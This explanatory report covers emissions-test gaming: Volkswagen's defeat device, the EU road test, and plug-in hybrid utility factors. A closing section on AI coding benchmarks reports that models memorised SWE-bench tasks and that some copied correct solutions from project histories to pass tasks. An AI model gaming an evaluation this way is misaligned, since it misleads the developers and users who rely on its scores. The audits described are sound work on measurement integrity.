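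| Car | NOx control | On the five routes | On the laboratory city cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catalyst that stores NOx | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | Urea injected into the exhaust | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| C | Urea injected into the exhaust | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

The university later confirmed that the two high-emitting cars had Volkswagen engines (*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, WVU Today, 2015).

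The road tests began with the engine warm, when the exhaust treatment should work best, so a cold engine could not explain the difference. Car B's equipment was also capable of meeting the limit. On a trip of about 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, the car averaged six times the limit but complied on flat stretches with the cruise control set to 120 km/h. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of fraud, and they warned against generalising from three cars. But their tests of the same cars on the road and in the laboratory gave the regulators a specific discrepancy to ask about.

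### From an unexplained gap to an admission

Describing how the work was divided, Thiruvengadam (2019), another member of the team, said that CARB "carried the torch". Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. CARB tested updated cars in May 2015 and found that they still polluted far too much. The company's explanations did not account for the results, and the regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without a better one. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen admitted to the regulators that the cars contained a defeat device.

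EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September. It covered about 482,000 cars sold since 2008, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen soon acknowledged that 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The regulators then changed how they tested. EPA announced within a week that it would screen for defeat devices, and CARB added tests outside the standard cycles. In these tests, an Audi and a Volkswagen with larger, 3.0-litre engines emitted up to nine times the limit (CARB, 2015). On 2 November EPA issued a second notice, for model years 2014 to 2016. Volkswagen admitted 17 days later that the device had been in all its American 3.0-litre diesels since 2009, which brought the total to about 590,000 cars (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*).

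### How the software recognised a test

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed the device from the code in the engine's computer and from technical documents shared by car-tuning enthusiasts. The code treated every drive as a test until something ruled that out. When the engine started, the code checked that temperatures and air pressure were within certain ranges, as they were on most ordinary trips too. It then compared the distance driven with the time elapsed.

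An official test cycle fixes both the distance and the time. The American city cycle, for example, covers about 18 km in 31 minutes. The code stored upper and lower bounds on distance for several such profiles, and the number of profiles grew to seven over the years. Once the car's distance had fallen outside the bounds for all of them, the computer switched to its road settings.

This detection did not have to be fully accurate, because if the code classed an ordinary drive as a test, the car just ran clean for longer. An error could expose the fraud only if the code classed a test as an ordinary drive.

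Exhaust gas recirculation lowers NOx but produces more soot, and the road settings could reduce it. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York's attorney general alleged that, without this reduction, the soot filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles instead of the required 120,000. They found a potential defeat device in 406 of the 926 software versions they examined. The share of cars affected may be different, because some versions may run in many more cars than others.

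Contag and colleagues also found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X. About 27 minutes after the engine started, the computer began to clean the car's NOx catalyst less often, which saved fuel. The NEDC lasts 20 minutes, so it would end before the change. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test, but a timer works without detecting one. Bosch supplied the computers to both manufacturers, and the researchers found strong evidence that Bosch wrote the code for both devices and that the manufacturers enabled it.

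### What European officials already knew

In 2011 the JRC, the Commission's research centre, reported that diesel cars emitted two to four times the NOx limit on average over whole road routes, and up to 14 times over shorter stretches. In 2013 it warned that cars built to the new Euro 6 standard might pollute more than the Euro 5 cars they replaced. ICCT (2014) combined the West Virginia results with European ones, covering 15 cars and 97 trips in total, and found average emissions about seven times the Euro 6 limit. All but one of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to the Commission's working group on road testing, so the people designing the new test already had much of the evidence.

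None of this led to enforcement, partly because the cars had passed the NEDC, which was all that compliance with the limit required. Officials blamed the excess emissions on a weakness in the test and set out to replace the test. The EU had banned defeat devices in 2007, but EUbusiness' *Clean up act on car emissions, MEPs tell EU* reports that no national authority suspected or searched for them. Car manufacturers, unlike truck manufacturers, did not have to disclose how their emission controls worked.

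National authorities also had reasons not to investigate more closely. According to the European Court of Auditors, manufacturers could choose which technical service tested their cars, most tests took place in the manufacturers' own laboratories, and fees from manufacturers were a significant source of income for the authorities and the technical services. The Commission could not withdraw an approval itself.

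The European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) concluded that member states had broken their legal duty to enforce the ban and that the Commission had failed to make them enforce it. It also concluded that manufacturers already had the technology to meet the limits on the road but had chosen cheaper systems that met them only in the laboratory. Manufacturers later passed the road test using urea injection that was already on the market, which supports this second conclusion.

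After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the emissions limit, by more than six times on average, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Most manufacturers did not deny that their emissions controls worked less well outside the test, but relied on an exemption in EU law for devices that protect the engine from damage.

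Many of these devices depended on temperature. In two Mercedes models, researchers found signs that exhaust treatment weakened when the air temperature crossed around 12°C, according to ICCT's *VW defeat devices*. Cold air can cause deposits in an engine, so the argument for exempting these devices had some basis, but much of Europe is colder than 12°C for months at a time. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on software from the update that Volkswagen had installed to remove its original defeat device. The software kept exhaust gas recirculation fully effective only between 15 and 33°C. The court held that a device which operates for most of the year under normal conditions cannot rely on the exemption.

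### A test on public roads

The new test is called Real Driving Emissions (RDE). A technician attaches portable analysers to the exhaust, and a driver takes the car into ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes. The trip is divided by speed into three parts of roughly equal length: urban (up to 60 km/h), rural (60 to 90 km/h) and motorway (above 90 km/h). To pass, the car must keep its average NOx below the limit both over the whole trip and in the urban part. The urban condition matters because the exhaust is cooler at low speeds, which makes urea injection less effective, and because many people live beside city streets.

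A road test needs limits on driving conditions, or a car could fail because of extreme weather. Under the rules as first adopted, normal conditions meant temperatures from 0 to 30°C and altitudes up to 700 metres. Extended conditions widened those ranges to −7 to 35°C and up to 1,300 metres, and the tester divided any emissions measured in them by 1.6. Other rules exclude trips with very aggressive or unusually gentle driving.

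The route and traffic vary from test to test within those boundaries, so engineers have no single sequence to program into the car. This variation also makes RDE less repeatable than a laboratory test. Its instruments are also less precise than the laboratory's, which became the official reason for allowing higher emissions on the road.

### Bargaining over the conformity factor

The size of that allowance is set by the conformity factor, which is the permitted road emissions divided by the laboratory limit. The laboratory limit for Euro 6 diesels is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, so a factor of 2.1 allows 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road, 110% above the laboratory limit.

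| Stage | New models from | All new cars from | Factor | Diesel road limit (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's first proposal | – | – | 1.6 | 128 |
| Temporary limit | September 2017 | September 2019 | 2.1 | 168 |
| Second limit | January 2020 | January 2021 | 1.5, later cut to 1.43 | 120, later 114.4 |
| Later revision | September 2023 | September 2024 | 1.1 | 88 |

The Commission needed the agreement of a committee of national governments, which raised the factors it first proposed. *Dieselgate and the car lobby*, by the Greens/EFA group in the Parliament, which wanted tougher limits, reports that Italy favoured a high factor and Germany warned against "too much ambition". The committee approved the higher factors on 28 October 2015, nearly five years after work on the test began. The Parliament narrowly failed to veto them the following February.

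In *Bienkowska replies to EMIS Questions*, the industry commissioner, Bienkowska, argued that the temporary limit should be compared with what cars actually emitted. Average emissions were about 400 milligrams, she wrote, so even the temporary limit would cut them by more than half. That was true, but instrument error could not justify doubling the limit. When the EU later set the factor at 1.43, it attributed only the extra 0.43 to instrument error. The rest of the temporary allowance gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars. For American truck engines, the equivalent factor had been 1.25 since 2002.

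Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court. They argued that the Parliament and the national governments had set the 80-milligram limit in law, so the Commission could not relax it through a technical regulation. The EU's General Court agreed in December 2018 and annulled the factors, but left them in force for a time to avoid sudden uncertainty for manufacturers and buyers. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the judgment, ruling that the cities had no right to bring the case because the regulation did not directly concern them. It did not decide whether the Commission had been entitled to raise the limit.

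By then the argument mattered less because the technology had caught up. The Parliament had also called for a lower factor in April 2017, a request summarised in the European Commission's (2017) response, and later revisions lowered it.

### Emissions before and after

Before RDE, the legal limits had fallen faster than emissions on the road. The limit for diesels fell by 56%, from 180 milligrams under Euro 5 to 80 under the first version of Euro 6. Average road emissions fell by 44%, from about 800 milligrams to about 450, according to ICCT estimates cited by the European Court of Auditors, and were still more than five times the new limit.

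By November 2018, 463 diesel types from 28 brands had passed the road test in Germany by emitting no more than 168 milligrams of NOx. This is good evidence that RDE worked, since almost no diesel from a few years earlier could have passed. But an approval test measures what a new car emits on a valid trip, not what the average customer's car emits over its life. The auditors concluded that RDE had reduced NOx significantly and would have reduced it more with the original 128-milligram limit.

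The auditors also warned that manufacturers might now tune their cars to limit emissions only within the conditions the RDE test covers. The test does not cover driving below −7°C or aggressive driving, and environmental groups consider its ranges too narrow. In its *Recommendation following the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*, the European Parliament asked for the test to cover a wide range of temperatures, engine loads, speeds and altitudes, which would leave less room for such tuning. The auditors instead suggested testing cars already in use under conditions outside the RDE ranges, so that manufacturers could not rely on their cars being tested only within them.

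### Checks on cars already sold

Europe had few people to carry out tests outside the ranges. Germany, Spain, Luxembourg and Britain had not even penalised Volkswagen for its illegal software, so the Commission opened legal proceedings against them. A new type-approval law, adopted in 2018 and applied from September 2020, gave regulators more duties and the Commission more power.

Rules introduced alongside RDE also require the authority that approved a model to check that customers' cars still comply. The Commission expected the authorities in France, Spain and Luxembourg to check around five models a year each, with three to ten cars per model. The 2018 law adds market surveillance by a body separate from the one that approves cars. Each country must test one vehicle for every 40,000 registered there, and at least a fifth of those tests must cover emissions. For the Netherlands, with about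 455,000 registrations in 2016, this means testing 11 vehicles, at least three of them for emissions.

Those are small numbers, but the JRC also planned to test 40 to 50 models a year, slightly more than EPA had averaged between 2009 and 2013. The Commission can order recalls, suspend or withdraw an approval, and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle if no member state has already fined it. For a model that sold 100,000 cars, the maximum fine would be €3 billion. But the law gives little guidance on how high a fine should be, and national authorities had no history of fining manufacturers.

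Since May 2016, manufacturers have also had to declare any control that changes how the exhaust treatment works, and failing to declare one is itself a violation. This should make enforcement easier, because a regulator no longer has to prove what a piece of software was for.

Independent groups can apply for recognition to run their own tests, but few can afford the portable equipment, which costs about €80,000. Cheaper sensors that measure exhaust from the roadside are less accurate but good enough to identify cars worth testing properly.

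### Euro 7

The next standard, Euro 7, has applied to new car models since 29 November 2026 and will cover all new cars from 29 November 2027 (The Portugal Brief, *From 29 November, Europe Starts Counting the Particles*, 2026). It sets the first legal limits on particles from brakes and tyres and a minimum capacity that electric car batteries must retain. According to Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026), it focuses on these parts instead of tightening exhaust rules. Britain will adopt the standard on 29 November 2027 (Salisbury, *Government confirms Euro 7 for new vehicles*, 2026).

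Euro 7 keeps the road test for exhaust and adds on-board monitoring of emissions in use, much as new cars already record their fuel consumption. For brakes, it returns to the laboratory, where technicians run the brakes on a rig through a fixed sequence of stops and collect the particles. It does this because brake dust is hard to collect behind a moving car, but manufacturers will once again know the test in advance.

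### Who paid

Volkswagen paid far more in the United States than in Europe. Its American settlements included a $2.8 billion criminal fine, $1.45 billion in civil penalties, $2.9 billion for a fund to reduce NOx and $2 billion for electric-car charging and promotion. These total about $15,500 for each of the 590,000 cars, not counting the cost of buying cars back and compensating their owners. In Germany, Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi paid €1.8 billion to two state governments, or about €220 for each of the 8.2 million cars the group recalled in the EU. By early 2019 no member state had imposed a penalty under type-approval law.

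Volkswagen's share price fell by about a third within days of EPA's notice. Investors later sued the company in Germany for billions of euros, arguing that it should have warned them earlier.

American owners could sell their cars back or wait for an EPA-approved repair. In September 2017, EPA rejected Volkswagen's proposed repair for Passats with manual gearboxes. Most European owners got only a software update. Motoring clubs tested nine updated cars on a laboratory motorway cycle and found that NOx had fallen by 25% on average, but only to 590 milligrams per kilometre. Adding new exhaust equipment could cut emissions by 60 to 95%, but it cost much more.

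City residents breathed the pollution that the tests missed. The European Court of Auditors cites an estimate that air pollution causes more than 1,000 premature deaths a day in Europe. That estimate covers all pollutants and sources, not just diesel cars. Road transport produced 39% of the EU's NOx in 2015. Cities that restricted polluting cars often did so by Euro standard, which was a poor guide to what a diesel emitted on the road. As a result, some owners could no longer drive into city centres in cars they had bought as clean, while other cars that polluted just as much could still enter.

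Other manufacturers later had to recall cars over NOx too. By September 2018 the recalls covered 1.3 million cars from Renault and its partners, 1.1 million from Daimler and 470,000 from Fiat Chrysler. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler, which had revealed the agreement, paid no fine.

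In March 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case against Mercedes, that EU law protects individual buyers of cars with illegal defeat devices, even if the manufacturer was only negligent. In June, Germany's highest civil court set compensation at 5 to 15% of the purchase price. A buyer who paid €30,000 could claim between €1,500 and €4,500 without proving that anyone had intended to cheat.

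## Plug-in hybrids: correcting a test with data from cars in use

A plug-in hybrid has a combustion engine and a battery that its owner can charge from a socket. Its CO2 emissions depend heavily on how often the owner charges it, which no laboratory can measure. EU regulators therefore built an assumption about owners' behaviour into the official figure. Data from cars on the road showed that the assumption was far too optimistic, and since 2025 the EU has been correcting it without changing the laboratory test.

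### The utility factor

Under the WLTP, a laboratory measures a plug-in hybrid's emissions with a charged battery and with an empty one. The official value is a weighted average of the two:

official CO2 = UF × CO2 with a charged battery + (1 − UF) × CO2 with an empty battery

The utility factor (UF) is the assumed share of driving done on battery power. It comes from a curve that is the same for every manufacturer. The curve rises with the car's electric range because a longer range should cover more of a driver's trips.

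In *Good on Paper*, the blogger LeRaffl (2026) gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing with a charged battery and 160 grams per kilometre with an empty one. The car's official value is 40 grams if regulators assume that owners drive 75% of the distance on the battery, and 120 grams if they assume 25%.

The difference matters because the official value counts towards the manufacturer's fleet average. The EU-wide target for 2025 to 2029 is 93.6 grams. A plug-in hybrid counted at 40 grams offsets an ordinary car that emits 147, since the two average 93.5. If the hybrid were counted at 120 grams, it would exceed the target.

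### What the on-board meters record

The on-board meters in new cars record the total fuel a car has used and the total distance it has driven. Díaz and colleagues explain that in plug-in hybrids the meters also record distance, fuel and electricity for each operating mode. Manufacturers must show that the meters are accurate at type approval and in later checks on production.

Workshops read the meters during servicing and repairs, and since 2023 inspectors have also been able to read them at periodic technical inspections. Both need the owner's consent. Manufacturers and national governments send each year's readings to the Commission the following year, and the EEA publishes them, though by June 2026 it had published only the data that manufacturers collected.

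New cars rarely need a workshop, so their data arrive late. Díaz and colleagues' sample covered 54% of the plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 but only 16% of those registered in 2023. Some cars already send their readings to the manufacturer wirelessly, but these are more likely to be expensive models, which could skew a small sample.

Euro 7 requires new models to transmit the data wirelessly, which should shorten the delay and provide more readings per car. But the readings will still go to the manufacturer first, so regulators will depend on manufacturers for the data used to judge those same companies. Readings from national inspections could provide an independent check once the EEA publishes them.

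### Five times the official value

Díaz and colleagues found these gaps between official and on-road CO2 emissions:

| Year of registration | All plug-in hybrids | Petrol | Diesel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 265% | 257% | 370% |
| 2022 | 323% | 318% | 427% |
| 2023 | 401% | 387% | 736% |

A gap of 401% means the cars emitted about five times their official value. For cars without a plug, the 2023 gap was 19%.

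The size of the gap depends on how researchers average it. Suppose two plug-in hybrids both emit 140 grams on the road, but one has an official value of 20 grams and the other 40. Their gaps are 600% and 250%, an average of 425%. If researchers instead compare the two cars' total emissions, 280 grams on the road and 60 grams officially, the gap is 367%. Díaz and colleagues averaged the gaps of individual cars, which gives more weight to cars with very low official values. The Commission's researchers compared total emissions in *Towards zero CO2 emissions* and got somewhat lower gaps for plug-in hybrids, especially diesels.

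Newer data show an even larger gap. In September 2026 the campaign group published *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. TNW's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports that a car emitting 145 grams on the road counts as 24 grams towards its manufacturer's target.

The gap between official and actual fuel consumption has grown mainly because the official figures have fallen. Ariadne's *Real-world Fuel Consumption and Potential Future Regulation of Plug-In Hybrid Electric Vehicles*, by researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institute, covers about a million plug-in hybrids. The cars' actual consumption rose slightly between the 2021 and 2023 registration years, to 6.0–6.2 litres per 100 km, while the official figure for petrol models fell from 1.7 to 1.25 litres. Longer electric ranges are a likely reason for the fall, because they raise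 the utility factor whether or not owners charge more often.

### Not only a matter of charging

A car that burned no fuel with a charged battery and 7.4 litres with an empty one would have to drive 83% of its distance on the battery to average 1.25 litres. The cars in the meter data drove only about 27–31% of their distance on electricity.

One main reason for the gap between official and real-world emissions is that owners charge less than regulators assumed, according to *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News. The cars also burn more fuel than expected when the battery is charged. They covered about 40% of their distance in the mode that draws down the battery, and in that mode they still used 2.8 litres per 100 km because the engine often starts to help the electric motor. Even an owner who always kept the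 battery charged would therefore emit about 65 grams of CO2 per kilometre, more than twice the official value for a typical 2023 petrol plug-in hybrid.

This weakens the argument that manufacturers are being held responsible for their customers' habits. Although owners decide when to plug in, manufacturers choose how powerful the electric motor is and when the engine starts.

Plug-in hybrids still emit less than ordinary cars on average. *Towards zero CO2 emissions* puts petrol plug-in hybrids at 131 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the road, compared with 149 for other petrol hybrids and 166 for petrol cars without hybrid drive. The cars in these groups differ in size and power, so the averages do not show exactly how much a plug-in version reduces emissions. They do suggest a benefit, though a much smaller one than the official figures indicate.

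### Correcting the curve

In February 2023 the Commission adopted a regulation that lowered the utility factor in two steps, each applying to newly approved models first and to all new cars about a year later. The EEA published no meter data until 2024, so the Commission had to set the new factors from other evidence. Earlier studies had used drivers' logs, company-car records and surveys, and had found emissions three to five times the official values.

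The regulation changes a single number in the curve, a distance that sets how quickly the assumed electric share rises with range. A larger number means a lower utility factor for the same car. The table shows the gap that researchers estimate each version would leave for the cars in the meter data, and what it would mean for a car that emits 140 grams on the road:

| Version of the curve | Scaling distance | Estimated gap | Official value of the car |
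|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2024 | 800 km | Over 300% | Under 35 g |
| From 2025 | 2,200 km | About 100% | About 70 g |
| Next step | 4,260 km | About 40% | About 100 g |
| Matching the gap of ordinary cars | About 7,200 km | About 20% | About 117 g |

Plug-in hybrids would therefore still have about twice the gap of other cars even after the next step. Researchers generally date this step to 2027, but for newly approved models it was due on 29 November 2026, when Euro 7 began to apply to them.

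The curve also corrects only for the average owner. Two cars with the same range get the same factor, even if the owners of one charge every night and the owners of the other never do. The uniform discount on American fuel-economy labels from 1985 had the same weakness.

### Tightening each manufacturer's target

A separate mechanism could correct for differences between manufacturers. The EU's CO2 law requires the Commission to report by December 2026 on a method for adjusting each manufacturer's CO2 figure to data from cars in use, according to the European Parliament's *Fit for 55*. The adjustment could start in 2030, but Díaz and colleagues argue that the meter data would make it possible as early as 2027.

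They propose lowering a manufacturer's future targets in proportion to the growth in its gap. Suppose a manufacturer has a target of 90 grams and a gap of 20%, so its cars emit 108 grams on the road when it meets the target. If the gap grows to 26%, they emit 113 grams when it meets the same target. Lowering the target to about 86 grams brings the on-road figure back to 108. The manufacturer would then gain nothing from new ways to lower its test results, but it would keep the benefit of its original gap.

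The campaign group's *2025 PHEV report* (2025) recommends updating the utility factor regularly from 2030, with a separate correction for each manufacturer. This would reward manufacturers whose customers charge often, but it would also make compliance depend on what customers do after the sale. Plötz and Tal (2026), in *Regulate reality in vehicle emission policy*, acknowledge that this creates uncertainty for manufacturers, but note that companies can influence how people use their cars, for example by giving drivers feedback or improving access to charging. They also want regulators to anonymise and audit the data.

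### Easier to change than a test, and easier to postpone

Unlike the switch to the WLTP, changing the utility factor requires no new driving cycle or equipment, because the measurements with a charged and an empty battery stay the same. A factor based on data from cars in use is also hard to game, since engineers cannot tune a car to a record of what owners did. Manufacturers could still influence the result by controlling which readings reach the regulator.

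Unlike laboratory results, data from use are available only after people have bought and driven the cars. The meter data available in 2026 described cars up to five years old, and newer models with larger batteries may perform differently. Plötz and Tal therefore want to keep laboratory tests for approving new technology.

The EU converted its CO2 targets for the WLTP but not for the new utility factors. Each correction to those factors therefore makes the existing target harder to meet for manufacturers that sell many plug-in hybrids. These manufacturers have a strong reason to oppose the corrections, and the Commission can postpone one by amending a single number.

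### The 2026 dispute

Manufacturers and suppliers had opposed the corrections from the start. The suppliers' association CLEPA asked the EU in *CO2 standards amendment* to keep the 2024 factor. In August 2025 Ola Källenius, the head of Mercedes-Benz, called dropping the restriction "the logical option" in a letter quoted in InfluenceMap's *European Automotive Industry Seeks to Carve Out a Long-Term Role*. The industry repeated its request in March 2026 in *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6*, a letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The letter argued that cutting emissions while keeping European industry strong requires rules that do not favour one technology.

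The Commission said in June 2026 that it would go ahead with the next step. On 28 November, one day before the step took effect, it proposed to postpone it until 1 January 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km. The postponement would apply retroactively from 29 November, and from 2030 the Commission would update the factor regularly with data from cars in use.

The Commission argued that the delay would give manufacturers time to invest in better plug-in hybrids and would encourage longer ranges. Potter's *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* reports that the Commission also wanted to "maintain continuity and consistency" in the calculation. The German association VDA welcomed the proposal, saying it would especially help suppliers. Heute's *EU lockert Vorgaben für Plug-in-Hybride* (2026) reports that the industry still wants a permanent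 solution. Transport & Environment opposed any delay because the gap had widened every year since measurements began.

The Commission's case for longer ranges is plausible, but the data so far give it little support, since fuel consumption was no lower for cars registered in 2023 than for those registered in 2021. The 80 km threshold also gives manufacturers a new incentive to aim just above it, as they aimed just below the NEDC's weight limits, because a model with a range of 80 km would get a more lenient factor than one with a range of 79 km.

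The proposal was not yet final in early December 2026. The Commission had begun consulting national representatives in its Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, according to Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026), and LeRaffl reports that the committee was due to vote on 8 December. Member states and the European Parliament can still object. On 4 November, in a vote on a separate law, the Parliament's environment committee backed a weaker CO2 target for 2035 by 48 to 30, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026).

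### Who pays for a wrong assumption

A correction raises the official emissions of cars that manufacturers have already designed. Plug-in hybrids made up 9.8% of new EU registrations in the first half of 2026, according to TNW. If they make up a tenth of a manufacturer's sales and their average official emissions rise from 70 to 100 grams, the manufacturer's fleet average rises by 3 grams. The penalty is €95 for each gram over the target, multiplied by the number of cars registered. A manufacturer that registered a million cars and had exactly met its target would owe €285 million if it changed nothing else. The cost would build up gradually, because the correction applies only to newly approved models at first. The manufacturer could also avoid it by selling more electric cars.

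Manufacturers can fairly say that they planned their models around the EU's own rules. But they had known about the correction for more than three and a half years, and they had already benefited from the old factor. TNW cites an estimate that it had saved them billions of euros in fines, none of which the correction requires them to pay.

If regulators postpone the correction, a manufacturer that prepared for the stricter factor, for instance by investing in fully electric cars, loses part of its advantage over rivals that did not. Cummins made the same complaint in 2002 about a proposed delay for truck engines, and the judge kept the deadline. Researchers also estimate that, in Germany alone, cancelling the next step would add about 7 million tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2045, and that cancelling the 2025 step as well would have added 23–25 million. They assumed that the EU would keep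 its original target for 2035, and expected more emissions if it did not.

Transport & Environment estimates that the average plug-in hybrid costs its driver €500 a year more in fuel and charging than expected.

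## AI coding benchmarks and leaderboards: contamination, withdrawal and replacement

No regulator sets the tests that AI developers use to compare their models. A company can therefore drop a flawed benchmark whenever it likes, but it cannot make its rivals do the same. In February 2026, OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had put together itself, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew that recommendation.

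### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests models on problems that programmers have already solved in 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A model gets a written description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve it. The benchmark scores the result with hidden tests that the project's programmers wrote. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, while others check that the change has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

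This scoring needs no human judge, but it is accurate only if the tests accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one. Often they did not, because some tests checked for details that the description never mentioned and others failed only because of how the computer was set up. OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed independently by three software engineers and kept 500, which it published as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. The score became a standard figure in announcements of new models.

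### The audit of February 2026

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every fault they reported. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

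In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests were too narrow. One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and its hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation" that the description never mentions. A model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they covered work that the description left out. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three problems. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

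OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 did not reliably solve, so the 59.4% is a share of those tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The sample was likely to include overly strict tests, which cause failures, but to miss tests that accept wrong answers, which make a task look easy.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers during training. The tasks and the projects they come from are public, so a developer that trains on public code can easily include them by accident. OpenAI first noticed this when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that was not in the task description. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the setting had appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

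OpenAI used GPT-5 to check whether other companies' models had memorized the benchmark tasks. GPT-5 received each task with the correct fix and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it had memorized. A third model rated how much task-specific information the replies contained. In the most serious cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answer.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and all three reproduced parts of some tasks. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Given only one task's ID, Gemini produced details of the task's description and fix, including line numbers.

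This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but did not say how much more likely. Later results suggest that the effect could be large. If the 82 flawed tasks were close to impossible, a model without inside knowledge could solve only about 84% of the benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a score of 96.0%, so the model must have passed at least 62 of the 82. It may have remembered what the hidden tests required or worked this out from later versions of the software. Some of the tasks may also have been easier than OpenAI's reviewers thought.

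OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. On 23 February 2026, it announced that it had stopped reporting these scores and asked other developers to stop too and use SWE-bench Pro instead.

### SWE-bench Pro and its faults

SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks that usually require larger changes across several files. OpenAI questioned models about these tasks too and found much less contamination, with no model able to reproduce a complete fix.

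But the tests still came from existing software projects, and a critic objected to them the next day. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. In many of them, the tests barely checked the feature the model had to build. One task asked for a way to register without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. In another, programmers had mistakenly made the command "is not one of" do the same as "is one of". The benchmark copied the tests from before they fixed the mistake, so those tests required a wrong answer.

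The post asked developers not to switch to Pro. A reader later audited the whole benchmark and estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The reader reported this on the benchmark's GitHub page but got no reply.

On Pro's 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways:

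- AI agents ran the tests and investigated why models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and it retracted its recommendation. Some faults were small. In one task, the description asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

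The two reviews agreed in 74% of cases, which supports the estimate. But both started from the same filter, so nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, and the true share of broken tasks could be higher. The reviews also disagreed about lenient tests, which matter because they raise scores, while strict tests lower them. The engineers named lenient tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in only 4.1%.

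The best model scored 80.3% on Pro. Even if only 200 tasks were broken, just 72.6% were sound, so the model must have passed some broken ones. Strict tests alone cannot explain those passes, but lenient tests or copying could. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, found that some models had copied the correct solution from the project's record of past changes. It removed Pro from its ranking of coding tools in mid-June, about three weeks before OpenAI's retraction.

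Faulty grading therefore damaged Pro more than contamination did. New, unpublished tasks prevent contamination, but the tests that grade them can still be too strict or too lenient.

### Did other developers follow?

Anthropic followed OpenAI only partly and after a delay. Anthropic had reported both Verified and Pro for Claude Opus 4.5, before OpenAI's first audit, and continued to report both afterwards. The scores below come from a table by R&D World (2026) and from Anthropic's own documents:

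| Model | Published | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | By June 2026 | Not reported | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By June 2026 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | By June 2026 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 96.0% | 79.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Not reported | 81.2% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer lists Verified. It still reports Pro, almost two months after OpenAI's retraction.

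OpenAI had a commercial reason to abandon Pro. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had the top score, 80.3%, more than 20 points ahead of GPT-5.5. But outsiders had found faults similar to those OpenAI reported, and the LessWrong audit dates from when OpenAI was still recommending the test.

### The next set of tests

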